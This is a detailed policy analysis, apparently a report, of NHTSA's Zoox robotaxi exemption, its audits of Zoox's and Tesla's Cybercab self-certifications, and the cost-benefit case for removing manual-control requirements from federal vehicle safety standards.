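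Several supporters wrote about the benefits of driverless cars in general. CTA, a trade association for consumer technology companies, cited mobility for older and disabled people, fewer crashes due to human error, and American competitiveness. In *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, Crenshaw wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that China leads in miles driven, rides completed and vehicles in operation. The American Council of the Blind's *Support for Zoox's petition* (2026) and the R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favors free markets, also backed the application. Arguments about mobility and competitiveness are relevant to the public interest, which NHTSA must consider, but they do little to show that the pedal should be removed, since a robotaxi with a pedal could provide nearly all of these benefits.

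MEMA's argument came closer to the legal test. MEMA urged NHTSA to consider whether a vehicle achieves a rule's purpose rather than whether it contains the hardware the rule names. Its example was cameras that replace mirrors, which can widen the field of view and reduce blind spots. The example fits the statutory ground MEMA cited, developing a new safety feature, but Zoox had applied on the ground of equal overall safety. A camera does the mirror's job in a different way, so NHTSA can compare the two devices. Zoox's ADS takes over the driver's use of the brake pedal, but it doesn't give a passenger another way to countermand it.

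The Transportation Trades Department objected that passengers might be unable to get out after a failure or collision, that Zoox had described its operating conditions too vaguely, and that someone might hack the vehicle. The first objection is about doors and emergency releases, because a steering wheel doesn't help anyone out of a car. The second is fair, since the department could read only a redacted application. Hacking can affect any connected ADS, including one in a car with a steering wheel, but a pedal that worked independently of the ADS software could let a passenger stop a hijacked vehicle.

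The unions objected more generally to "governing by exemption". They predicted many more petitions if NHTSA granted this one, and feared that its terms would in practice become the standard for autonomous vehicles. They wanted enforceable rules first. Both sides had interests at stake, since union members drive for a living and the trade associations' members make or sell the technology.

### Equal to what?

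The statute compares the vehicle with "nonexempt vehicles" but doesn't specify who or what drives them. The comparison could be with an ordinary car driven by a human, or with the same robotaxi, run by the same ADS, with the required equipment added.

Suppose that human-driven cars have 10 serious crashes per million trips and that a robotaxi without a brake pedal has 6. If the same robotaxi would have 5 with a pedal, because passengers would occasionally catch a mistake, then removing the pedal has made it less safe, even though it is still safer than a human-driven car. But passengers might also cause crashes by braking for no reason. In that case the robotaxi might have 7 crashes with a pedal, and removing the pedal would make it safer. A company can't tell which case it is in by comparing its robotaxi with human drivers.

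Insurance Journal (2026) described Zoox as claiming that its vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones. NHTSA acknowledges that it has no standard for an ADS's driving and cannot demand a higher level of safety in an exemption decision, which suggests a narrower comparison. Axios takes this to mean that such decisions concern the vehicle's performance, not the overall safety of the self-driving technology.

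That leaves the most important part of a robotaxi's safety largely outside the equal-safety finding. If two robotaxis have identical brakes but one takes half a second longer to recognize a pedestrian, the slower one travels another 7 meters at 50 km/h (31 mph) before it starts to slow down. A stopping-distance test that begins when the brakes are applied gives both vehicles the same result. It also wouldn't show whether either vehicle could recognize a police officer's hand signal or decide when to pull out across traffic.

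NHTSA's interim guidance suggests that applicants describe their earlier testing, any deaths or injuries, how the automated driving system responds to emergencies, how first responders can move the vehicle and how many remote assistants are on duty for each vehicle. The agency presents this information as helpful rather than compulsory. Applicants may use it to support their safety argument, but NHTSA says it is mainly meant to inform the public-interest finding and the operating conditions.

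NHTSA has good reason for its restraint, because refusing Zoox an exemption over its ADS would hold the company to a requirement that competitors with conventional cars don't face and that has little to do with pedals. The weakness is in the federal standards as a whole, and it also affects driverless cars that have steering wheels.

However, a passenger behind a working wheel may be able to correct an ADS, if only rarely, while a passenger in Zoox's vehicle can't. The quality of the ADS therefore matters somewhat more without manual controls. NHTSA can miss this if its comparison treats the ADS as the same in both vehicles.

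A House committee's draft transport bill from May 2026, the BUILD 250 Act, would address the driving directly by requiring a "safety case" for commercial vehicles with an ADS, such as self-driving trucks. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, the manufacturer would have to document that its vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The manufacturer would also have to explain how the ADS recognizes the limits of its operating conditions, responds to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and reaches a minimal risk condition. The firm reported that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled.

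Even with a clear comparison, no company could prove equal safety from road deaths before launching a large fleet. If a fleet drives N miles without a death, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below about 3/N per mile. US roads have had roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in recent years, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. If each of Zoox's 105 vehicles drove 50,000 miles a year, that would take about 48 years. A fleet of 5,000 would take one year. Less serious crashes happen more often and so provide evidence sooner, but they don't show how often rare fatal mistakes occur. NHTSA could not have waited for that proof, and a limited deployment is one way to get it.

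### Oversight after the exemption

NHTSA relies on conditions to supervise the driving that it did not measure beforehand. Baker Donelson's summary of the main terms includes:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not run in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight.
- Zoox must disclose major software and hardware releases to NHTSA.
- It must report each month on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and occasions when the ADS disengages.
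- It must also report incidents by set deadlines and provide crash data, video and police reports.

NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the permission to operate. If it identifies an imminent safety risk, it can order the whole fleet to stop. Baker Donelson calls this a "kill switch", but it does not replace a passenger's stop control, because it addresses fleet-wide dangers rather than a problem in one vehicle, such as smoke in the cabin.

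These terms meet some of the unions' demands. The Transportation Trades Department had asked NHTSA to require data on malfunctions and remote interventions, and to approve any change in operating conditions beforehand. Zoox must now go back to NHTSA if it wants to operate beyond its current permission.

That permission is an Operational Authorization. In the past, NHTSA seldom attached conditions to general exemptions, and when it did, it fixed them for the life of the vehicle. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains why this worked poorly for automated vehicles. A service that starts at low speed in a small area may later have very different capabilities, and officials had to anticipate those changes before approving the first vehicle.

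NHTSA's ability to revise the exemption's terms puts outsiders at a disadvantage. The public could comment before NHTSA granted the exemption, but the agency can make later changes by letter. It says it will place each authorization in the public docket upon issuing it. Under the interim guidance, it discusses the conditions with the applicant in advance and aims not to burden the company unduly. Safety groups and unions have no comparable role in those discussions, although anyone may petition NHTSA to change or end the exemption.

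The authorizations are part of a wider effort to make exemptions easier to obtain. In April 2025 NHTSA opened its research and demonstration exemptions, previously limited to imported vehicles, to vehicles built in the United States. NHTSA (2025) announced the faster process for commercial exemptions that June. In July 2026 it added the interim guidance, which describes the evidence officials find useful, and a rule that lets an exemption cover vehicles built before it takes effect. That rule could help a company like Zoox use an existing demonstration fleet commercially.

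NHTSA can also use its powers over safety defects, whether or not a vehicle has an exemption. Transport Topics reports that Zoox recently recalled its software over how the vehicles navigate heavy smoke. Tests of wipers, mirrors or brake pedals would not have uncovered that problem. Federal oversight can therefore cover the behavior of an ADS, but this recall came after the vehicles were on the road.

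Crash reports help NHTSA find such defects. Between June 2025, when revised reporting rules took effect, and the end of that year, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up with companies on both kinds of report had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The counts don't give a crash rate because they don't include miles driven, and a report does not mean that the automation was at fault. This record is better evidence that NHTSA follows up on crashes than that any company's vehicles are as safe as compliant ones.

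The long-term answer is a standard for the driving itself. NHTSA began work on performance requirements in March 2026, and it funds A2SCEND, a consortium in partnership with an affiliate of SAE, to speed them up. According to Baker Donelson, the agency also wants to use reports from exempted vehicles in this work. But A2SCEND is due to run until about a year after Zoox's exemption expires, so Zoox may build all 5,000 vehicles before a performance standard exists.

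An earlier proposal, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), would have brought more scrutiny before deployment through a voluntary national program in which companies submitted independent assessments of their safety processes. Outside assessors can't prove that a vehicle will drive well, but they can test a company's evidence without waiting for crashes.

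The order in which NHTSA finishes its current projects could affect how closely it supervises later robotaxis. Once it amends the brake standard and the others that prevent approval of vehicles without manual controls, a new robotaxi without them could comply in full. Its manufacturer would need no exemption, so NHTSA could no longer impose weather limits, remote assistants and monthly reports as conditions of one. NHTSA would still have its defect powers and crash reporting. If the amendments arrive before the performance standard, later robotaxis without a brake pedal could face lighter federal supervision than Zoox's first commercial fleet.

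## The claim that a rule does not apply to a car without a driver

A company that petitions for an exemption accepts that a standard applies to its car. Zoox in 2022 and Tesla in 2026 did not accept this, and each certified a car without a steering wheel or pedals as meeting every applicable standard. Such a certification depends largely on the manufacturer's own initial decision about which standards apply.

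### The argument in steps

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Requirements such as a foot brake or a mirror exist to help a human driver.
- This car never has a human driver.
- A requirement that can help nobody in a particular car does not apply to that car.
- The manufacturer may therefore certify the car without an exemption.

The fullest public statement of this reasoning is a subtler version in a sworn letter that Zoox (2022) sent to NHTSA. Where a standard could be read to require particular hardware, Zoox looked at the requirement's safety purpose, its origins and NHTSA's reasons for adopting it. Zoox argued that a car can comply by achieving what the hardware was for, since the Safety Act defines a standard as a minimum level of performance and NHTSA must consider whether a standard is appropriate for the type of vehicle.

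Zoox also cited occasions when NHTSA had read old wording flexibly. In 1999 the agency considered a hybrid car whose start/stop system broke the literal terms of FMVSS 102, the gear-shifting standard. NHTSA read the rule as restricting only a driver's use of the starter, and said it would update the text later. In 2016 it read the phrase "service brake to be depressed" in FMVSS 114 as letting the vehicle apply the brake itself.

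The 2016 letter is the closest precedent for a car without a pedal, but it doesn't go far enough. The word "depressed" doesn't specify what does the pressing, whereas "foot control" describes the control itself. NHTSA made both of those interpretations itself, while a manufacturer that certifies on its own interpretation has no assurance that the agency will agree.

Zoox had stronger support for its argument about testing. A December 2020 notice, which the company quotes, reversed what NHTSA had told Google in 2016. A manufacturer that acts in good faith and with reasonable care may now certify a car even if NHTSA cannot run the exact test. This helps Zoox with the stability-control test, but not with a standard that requires the equipment itself.

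### A foot control and a mirror

The brake standard, FMVSS 135, requires that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control." That requirement doesn't mention a driver. The standard's stated purpose is safe braking in normal and emergency driving, which passengers and pedestrians need whether a person or a computer is driving. The premise that the rule exists to help a driver is therefore true of the foot control but not of the standard as a whole.

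FMVSS 135 applies to passenger cars as a class, with no exception in the current text for driverless ones, and Zoox chose to classify its vehicle as a passenger car. A manufacturer could reply that only the one sentence does not apply and that its car meets all the stopping distances. That is a sensible way to regulate a driverless car, and NHTSA has proposed an amendment that would do much the same.

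The argument is much stronger for mirrors. FMVSS 111 requires a passenger car to have inside and outside mirrors of "unit magnification", meaning flat mirrors that don't shrink the image. The standard's stated purpose is to prevent deaths and injuries that happen when a driver lacks a clear view to the rear. It specifies what the outside mirror must show the driver, using distances measured from the driver's eyes. Without an occupant behind a steering control, there is no eye position to measure from, so nobody can determine whether a mirror complies.

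The mirror rule arguably does not apply to a car without a driver, because nobody can measure whether such a car meets it. The text still says that each passenger car must have the mirrors, and passengers have some use for them, but NHTSA would find it harder to defend a literal reading of this rule than of the brake rule.

A manufacturer may not sell a car that fails even one applicable standard, so showing that the mirror requirements don't apply is not enough. The argument must also work for the sentence requiring a foot control, which is its hardest test. It fails there because it assumes that a requirement lapses when it has nobody to help. NHTSA can amend a requirement that no longer serves its purpose, but it is much less clear that a manufacturer can treat the requirement as already gone.

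### Zoox's certificate, 2022 to 2025

In the spring of 2022, Zoox told NHTSA that it intended to certify its robotaxi, and invited officials to its offices in Foster City, California. It certified the vehicle on June 30 and attached a certification label.

The company's letter describes considerable work behind that label. Zoox says it could assess 20 standards using NHTSA's published test procedures exactly as written, and four more with minor adjustments. For another three, it developed its own procedures "for applying the controls", presumably because a technician would normally press a pedal or turn a wheel. It hired many of the test houses that NHTSA uses. The letter gives good reason to think Zoox took the performance requirements seriously, but a car can pass every braking test without having a foot control.

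In September 2022 NHTSA issued a Special Order, a legal demand for sworn answers, asking how Zoox had certified the vehicle. The public copy of Zoox's November reply gives its general legal argument but redacts nearly all the answers on individual standards, so outsiders cannot see how Zoox dealt with the foot control.

The reply did not satisfy the agency, which opened an audit query (AQ23001), an investigation of the basis for a certificate, on March 3, 2023. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), which summarizes the opening of the investigation, lists one vehicle. Inspectors later examined two, and NHTSA sent Zoox their report in December 2024. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the report listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight safety rules, while Zoox maintained that its vehicle complied. NHTSA's 2026 exemption for Zoox also covers parts of eight standards, which suggests that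 the inspectors found much the same gaps that the company later asked the agency to excuse.

NHTSA never issued a final ruling on Zoox's argument. After talks with the agency, Zoox applied in June 2025 for an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles. NHTSA granted it on August 4 and closed the audit the same day, 29 months after opening it. By then the audit covered 64 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary, calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles instead of seeking an available exemption.

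The terms went against Zoox's original position. In its exemption letter, NHTSA (2025) required the company to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles met all applicable standards. Zoox also had to add labels inside and outside each vehicle warning that it was subject to an exemption. The company could not keep any fares, and it could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of operation and met with officials. The exemption did not cover some 2023 model-year vehicles, which Zoox had already taken off public roads.

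The outcome doesn't prove that Zoox's reading was wrong, because a company may accept such terms to get certainty even if it still thinks it is right. But Zoox had made a careful case, with test results and precedents, and NHTSA's inspectors still reported apparent violations. Tesla could not reasonably have expected the agency to accept the same argument without question.

### The Cybercab and the 21 requests

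Tesla began paid rides in its two-seat Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, sent dozens of the cars onto the city's streets, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla had told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as compliant with all applicable standards.

NHTSA opened its second audit of this kind, AQ26002, the same day. The opening summary, *OVSC Resume* (2026), estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles. Among other things, the agency wanted to know how far Tesla's certificate depended on deciding that some standards did not apply. Tesla had not publicly explained its legal reasoning. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) calls inapplicability the "likely defense", but that is the journalist's inference.

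A week later the agency demanded sworn answers to 21 requests. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) covers these main subjects:

| Request | What Tesla must tell NHTSA |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The cars' automation level, label, number and operating conditions, and plans to expand |
| 3, 4 and 8 | Which standards Tesla certified to, how it chose them and how it established compliance |
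| 5 to 7 | Whether a person can drive with temporary controls, and whether the certificate relied on them |
| 9 | Any evidence that the cars fail a standard, including tests that Tesla considered invalid |
| 10 | Any standard for passenger cars that Tesla considers inapplicable, with its full reasons |
| 11 to 13 | Dashboard controls and warning lights, the gear display and turn signals |
| 14 to 17 | Mirrors and the rearview image |
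| 19 | How a car without a brake pedal meets the foot-control requirement |

Request 10 requires Tesla to say whether it treated any standard as inapplicable because the standard's drafters had not foreseen a vehicle that drives itself. Tesla must then say whether its certificate depends on that reasoning or on other facts. It could not answer by saying only that it met every "applicable" standard.

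NHTSA reminded Tesla that no manufacturer can certify compliance with the foot-control provision without a foot-operated service brake, according to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). In its order, the agency also asks how the cars comply without an exemption.

Request 13 concerns turn signals that cancel themselves when the steering wheel turns back. NHTSA had asked Zoox the same question in 2022. This part of the lighting standard comes close to requiring a steering wheel, though a manufacturer could argue that an automated driving system achieves the same result by switching off the signals itself.

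The maximum fine for failing to answer fully or truthfully is about $139 million, a figure cited in press coverage. The fine is capped at $27,874 a day, so a single continuing violation would take almost 14 years to reach that total. Falsifying or withholding information can also bring criminal penalties, including up to 15 years in prison, which are probably a stronger reason for an executive to be careful.

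### What "permanently attached" implies

NHTSA's opening summary says that the Cybercab lacks "permanently attached, conventional manual controls". This wording leaves open whether Tesla's staff can attach a steering wheel and pedals for a test and then remove them. CarScoops points out that the order does not establish that Tesla did this.

If Tesla fitted a temporary pedal and counted it as the foot control that FMVSS 135 requires, it would have to explain how removing the pedal was legal under the Safety Act's ban on disabling required equipment.

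Tesla could reply that the pedal was only test equipment, used for example to measure stopping distance. In that case Tesla removed nothing the car needed, and NHTSA's 2020 notice would support a modified test. But then the pedal would not help satisfy the foot-control requirement, and Tesla would have to argue that the requirement doesn't apply.

Temporary controls would also weaken the premise that the car never has a human driver. They would weaken it slightly if technicians used them only in a factory or on a test track, and more if staff regularly drove the cars on public roads, because a human driver would then be using the pedal and mirrors.

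### Tesla's confidential reply

Tesla had until September 30 to answer. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA extended the deadline to October 30. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported on November 6 that the public version of Tesla's reply consisted of one sentence, "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

NHTSA can read Tesla's full reply and can still investigate, but the secrecy prevents anyone else from checking Tesla's reasoning. A company may have good reason to protect test data and engineering details, but its interpretation of a public regulation is much less obviously a trade secret. Zoox redacted its detailed answers in 2022 but still published its legal framework.

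As of October 23, NHTSA had not announced any finding that the Cybercab violates the standards, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). The agency does not appear to have made a decision since Tesla replied.

Tesla vice president Lars Moravy said on October 21 that the company aimed to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of the year. *MKBHD Orders a Tesla Cybercab to Decide Head-Shaving Bet* (Malik, 2026) reported that Tesla opened orders by invitation in mid-November at $29,990, with deliveries due in December. Musk expects Tesla to keep most of the cars for its own ride service.

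The risks are greater when the cars are sold to private buyers. Zoox told NHTSA in 2022 that it would keep its whole fleet under its direct control and could therefore fix any problem quickly. Tesla would have less control over cars that customers own, and a customer who had relied on the certificate could end up with a car that was never legal to sell.

### Does the Zoox exemption help Tesla?

NHTSA says existing standards remain in force until it finishes amending them. It has begun eight rulemakings, on subjects including brake pedals, wipers, lights and mirrors, and expects to finish them "in the coming months". Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said it supports automated vehicles but must "ensure that all of our laws are followed".

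The amendments are some evidence for NHTSA's reading. If the foot-control requirement had never applied to driverless cars, the agency would have less need to remove it for them. This isn't conclusive, because regulators sometimes amend a rule only to make it clearer. In 1999 NHTSA allowed a flexible reading of the gear-shifting standard while it planned to change the text, and Tesla could ask for the same treatment now.

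Others, including Axios in a headline, see the exemption that NHTSA gave Zoox in July 2026 as good news for Tesla. The agency granted it after accepting that a passenger vehicle without a brake pedal can be at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. It would now struggle to argue that leaving out the pedal is dangerous in itself. Officials who have approved one such car may also be reluctant to order another off the road for lacking a brake pedal.

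The same exemption weakens Tesla's legal argument, because NHTSA would not have needed to exempt Zoox from a rule that did not apply. The safety finding concerned Zoox's vehicle and the evidence Zoox submitted, and it came with operating conditions that Tesla has not accepted. The exemption is therefore a reason for NHTSA to be lenient about the remedy, but not to accept the certificate.

*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) raises the possibility that Tesla is acting ahead of a rule change rather than defying a settled rule. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) similarly reports that Tesla and the Trump administration both want to clear the way for autonomous vehicles but may disagree about the pace. This may well describe the politics, but a manufacturer legally certifies that a car meets the standards in force on the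 day it was built, so a later amendment would not make an earlier certificate true.

### What the next manufacturer could do

If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certificate, the next company with a similar car would have little reason to request an exemption and accept its conditions. Zoox would be at a disadvantage because it requested an exemption and accepted both the conditions and an annual limit on its fleet.

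A finding against Tesla would lead later manufacturers to seek an exemption or wait for the amended rules. Tesla would have to stop selling the cars and remedy those already built, and it could not add the missing pedals through a software update. It could instead ask for an exemption, which NHTSA now allows to cover existing vehicles. The estimated 1,000 Cybercabs would fall under the annual limit of 2,500.

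NHTSA could also settle the matter as it did with Zoox, by granting an exemption and leaving the legal argument undecided. Other companies might then conclude that they can launch first and negotiate later. Zoox's experience gives them little encouragement, because the company waited four years between its certificate and its commercial exemption. Tesla has charged for rides from the first day, so it would benefit far more from the same settlement.

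The rules may change before any of these decisions is made. If the Tesla audit takes as long as Zoox's did, it will end in February 2029. Once the amendments take effect, the next manufacturer could certify a new car without a pedal and would not need to argue that the amended requirements don't apply to it. The dispute would then matter mainly to Tesla and to owners of Cybercabs built under the old rules.

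## Needless cost: rewriting the safety standards

NHTSA holds that the brake rule currently applies to cars without drivers. It wants to change the rule because it thinks equipment for a driver in such a car costs money and protects nobody. The amendments could end the dispute over the Cybercab.

Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said on CNBC that requiring a brake pedal would be like telling Henry Ford he couldn't build the Model T because it had no horseshoes, according to Overdrive's *DOT clearing way for driverless trucks with wiper, mirror, steering exemptions*. In a January 2026 notice, NHTSA used the heading "vestigial" for standards that specify hardware and tests suited to the cars of the 1970s or 1980s.

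The argument is that a safety standard should require only what meets a safety need. Equipment for a driver meets none in a car that nobody can drive, so NHTSA should stop making manufacturers pay for it. Few people would dispute the principle or that the equipment costs money, so the argument depends on whether the equipment has any safety use. The horseshoe comparison assumes that it has none, as horseshoes would have had no use on a Model T. But a brake pedal in a robotaxi would slow the vehicle if somebody pressed it.

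### What the 2022 rule changed

NHTSA began with the standards that protect people in a crash. It proposed changes on March 30, 2020, received 45 comments and published the final rule on March 30, 2022. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the law firm Sidley, counts 13 amended standards.

The main change concerns the left front seat, where the old standards assumed a driver behind a steering wheel. If a vehicle has no manual driving controls, NHTSA now treats that seat as a passenger seat, and it must protect its occupant as well as the right front seat does. Two standards on injuries caused by steering equipment no longer apply to such a vehicle. FMVSS 203 protects drivers who are thrown against the steering control, and FMVSS 204 limits how far the steering column may move backward in a crash.

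The case for dropping requirements that safety doesn't need is strong here. A car without a steering column doesn't need protection against steering column injuries, and a vehicle that carries only cargo has no occupants to protect. NHTSA also limited the rule to conventional forward-facing seats because it wanted more research on how to protect people who sit sideways or facing each other.

### Where the $2.5 billion comes from

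NHTSA estimated that leaving out manual steering controls would save $995 per vehicle, in 2018 dollars. It started with the production cost of the controls and subtracted the cost of extra safety equipment for the left front seat. The saving was between $636 and $1,350 in 90% of the agency's 50,000 simulated outcomes.

The number of vehicles is much harder to predict. NHTSA projected that Americans would buy 18.7 million new cars and light trucks in 2050. It assumed that 31% of them, or 5.8 million, would be driverless-only, a share it took from a 2018 scenario by the US Energy Information Administration. At $995 per vehicle, the saving in 2050 comes to about $5.77 billion.

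Money saved in 2050 is worth less than money saved now, so NHTSA discounted the total to 2022. Discounting at 3% a year for 28 years divides the total by about 2.29, which gives $2.5 billion. At 7%, the divisor is about 6.65 and the result is $0.9 billion. (One passage of the rule gives $0.7 billion, but the agency's tables have $0.9 billion, which matches the calculation.) These figures cover the vehicles sold in one year, not all the savings up to 2050.

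| Scenario for 2050 | Driverless-only vehicles sold | Value in 2022 at 3% | Value in 2022 at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High adoption | 5.8 million | $2.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| High adoption, but 30% of these sales go to dual-mode vehicles | About 4.1 million | $1.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Low adoption | 1% of all new vehicles | About $60 million | About $20 million |

The low case's $60 million saving doesn't quite match its stated 1% share of sales. One percent of 18.7 million vehicles is 187,000, which would save about $81 million at 3%. A saving of $60 million implies about 138,000 vehicles, or 0.7% of sales, so NHTSA may have rounded the share up. The estimated benefit still falls by a factor of about 40 if few people buy driverless-only cars.

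In the middle case, NHTSA assumed that one-third of private buyers and one-seventh of fleet buyers would choose a vehicle that a person can also drive. The agency allowed that many private buyers might want a steering wheel even if the law no longer required one.

NHTSA did not put a figure on any other benefit, but it listed several that it could not quantify, including less paperwork, more certainty for manufacturers and the value to passengers of a rearranged cabin.

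Manufacturers could not save the $995 immediately because the brake standard still required a foot control. NHTSA acknowledged in 2022 that a car without manual controls might still need an exemption. The saving therefore also depends on later amendments, and NHTSA would count it twice if it also credited the full amount to the brake rule.

### An assumption of no change in risk

In its cost analysis, NHTSA assumed that removing steering controls brings no "direct safety benefit or detriment" to people in driverless-only vehicles, because the rule did not change any requirement for the vehicles' safety performance. That is a reason to leave the effect out of the calculation, but it is not evidence that the effect is zero.

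The assumption that removing manual controls has no effect on safety is more or less plausible depending on what the manufacturer would otherwise have fitted. NHTSA wrote of sparing companies "redundant" controls in vehicles that a person could not drive anyway. A steering wheel that isn't connected to anything can't prevent a crash, so removing it makes no difference to safety. But a company that had to fit a wheel might well fit a working one, as Waymo's current cars have. Removing a working wheel could raise or lower the risk, and assuming no effect is then only a guess that the increases and decreases cancel out.

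NHTSA recognized an indirect effect. If driverless-only cars became cheaper or more attractive, people would use them more. Some would switch from conventional cars, and the effect on safety would depend on which kind of car had fewer crashes per mile. Others would make trips they would not otherwise have made, which could only add crashes. The agency said it could not estimate the overall result without knowing future crash rates and demand.

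### How much added risk would cancel the saving

A small change in risk would outweigh $995. US agencies compare risk with money using the "value of a statistical life", which measures how much people will pay for a slightly lower chance of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's value was roughly $10 million in 2018 dollars.

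Dividing $995 by $10 million gives about 0.0001, so removing the controls would stop being worthwhile if it caused more than one extra death per 10,000 vehicles over their working lives. NHTSA's low estimate of $636 gives a threshold of about 1 in 15,700, and its high estimate of $1,350 gives about 1 in 7,400. For the 5.8 million vehicles in the high-adoption scenario, the central estimate gives a threshold of about 580 extra deaths over their working lives.

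The same calculation counts any reduction in risk from removing the controls as a benefit. If removal prevented one death per 10,000 vehicles, perhaps because passengers could no longer interfere with the ADS, it would add about $1,000 per vehicle in safety benefits, roughly doubling the total benefit.

If each vehicle travels 200,000 miles, 10,000 vehicles would be involved in about 24 deaths at the recent US rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. The table shows what share of those deaths the controls would have to prevent, net of any they cause, to be worth $995.

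| Safety of the ADS without manual controls | Deaths per 10,000 vehicles | Share that controls would have to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Same death rate as today's roads | 24 | About 4% |
| Half that rate | 12 | About 8% |
| One-fifth | 4.8 | About 21% |
| One-twentieth | 1.2 | About 83% |

If an ADS is no safer than today's traffic, the controls would justify their cost if passengers could use them to prevent one death in 24. If the ADS has eliminated 95% of the deaths, the controls would have to prevent nearly all of the rest. The cost argument for removing the controls therefore gets stronger as automated driving gets safer. NHTSA can't say where a vehicle belongs in the table, because it has no standard for how well an ADS drives.

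Several refinements would move the threshold a little. Discounting would allow slightly more deaths, because the saving comes when the vehicle is built and the deaths come later. Counting injuries would allow fewer, as would the department's practice of raising the value of a life as incomes grow.

The $995 also covers a full set of steering controls. A cheaper part would have to prevent far fewer deaths to justify its cost. If a brake pedal cost $100, for example, it would pay for itself by preventing one death per 100,000 vehicles.

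### The safety groups' objections

About 25 of the 45 commenters agreed that the 2022 rule was needed, and GM and Waymo both supported it. The most direct objection came from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, which wanted NHTSA to keep manual controls in vehicles until someone had proved that automated controls were at least as safe. The group wrote that manual controls might be "deployable only as needed" but were "an absolute necessity" for the many emergencies that automated vehicles would meet, including unforeseen ones.

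The group's 2020 statement that fully autonomous vehicles did not exist is out of date, since companies now sell rides in them. Its point about unforeseen emergencies still applies, because NHTSA's assumption of zero does not account for them.

Deployable controls could help someone move a stopped car, but not avert an imminent collision. They would also eliminate the $995 saving and require the manufacturer to pay for the mechanism that stows them. To justify their cost, they would need to prevent at least one death per 10,000 vehicles, or an equivalent amount of other harm.

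The rule allows but does not require such a design. NHTSA told the Center that the two steering-control standards apply whenever the wheel is not stowed. Tesla had asked about the driver's seat in a car with stowable controls, and the agency replied that the seat must be available whenever the controls are in place.

Other groups objected mainly to NHTSA's priorities. The National Safety Council called the rule premature, since most of the vehicles that might benefit were still being designed, and wanted the agency to require driver-assistance technology instead. Consumer Reports also asked why NHTSA was removing barriers when it could be requiring proven safety technology, though it thought the rule's narrow scope was appropriate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, feared that NHTSA was opening a path to market without setting basic rules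 for how an ADS should behave.

NHTSA replied that it was already working on rules for automatic emergency braking. It said manufacturers needed to know how the crash standards applied to new designs, and the rule would ensure their passengers got the same protection as anyone else. It told IIHS that the federal standards already allowed an ADS in a car with conventional controls, but that a car without them might still need an exemption from other standards.

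These were good answers for a rule about air bags and seat belts. The answer to IIHS is now weaker, because the 2026 proposals are meant to make those exemptions unnecessary.

### The 2026 proposals

In 2026 NHTSA turned to the standards meant to prevent crashes. Its new exceptions apply to vehicles without "manually operated driving controls", which the 2022 rule defined as a system that an occupant could use to steer the vehicle or control its speed continuously and in real time.

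| Standard | Change for vehicles without manual driving controls | Stage at the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 102, gear shifting | No gear display | Proposed |
| FMVSS 103 and 104, defrosting and wipers | Exceptions from requirements that serve a driver's view | Proposed |
| FMVSS 110, tire placard | Placard goes on the left side of the vehicle | Proposed |
| FMVSS 135, brakes | No foot or hand control; on-board systems activate the brakes | Proposed |
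| FMVSS 101, controls and displays | To be set out in a proposal | Planned |
| FMVSS 108, lights | To be set out in a proposal | Planned |
| FMVSS 111, mirrors and rearview display | To be set out in a proposal | Planned |
| FMVSS 126, stability control | To be set out in a proposal | Planned |
| FMVSS 201 and 208, sun visors and warning labels | To be set out in a proposal | Planned |

The argument that a requirement serves no safety need in driverless vehicles is strongest in NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026). A gear display keeps drivers from selecting the wrong gear or forgetting which one they are in, which can make a car accelerate unexpectedly. In a driverless-only vehicle, the automated driving system selects and tracks the gear, and passengers can't change it, so the display isn't needed to prevent those mistakes. It also wouldn't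 tell passengers or pedestrians what the vehicle was about to do.

NHTSA named lower compliance costs as the main benefit of this change but gave no figure. It could not predict how many vehicles the change would affect, and it thought cost figures from conventional cars might be misleading. It also believed that, without the amendment, manufacturers would seek exemptions instead of fitting the display.

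That belief affects what counts as a saving. If a company would never have fitted the display, the amendment saves it only the cost of applying for an exemption. In 2022, NHTSA had instead counted the price of the parts. Both approaches can be right, because the annual cap on exempt vehicles is high enough for a small fleet but too low for a mass-market car. The $995 estimate suits a mass market, and it probably overstates what a small robotaxi fleet gains from a change in the rules.

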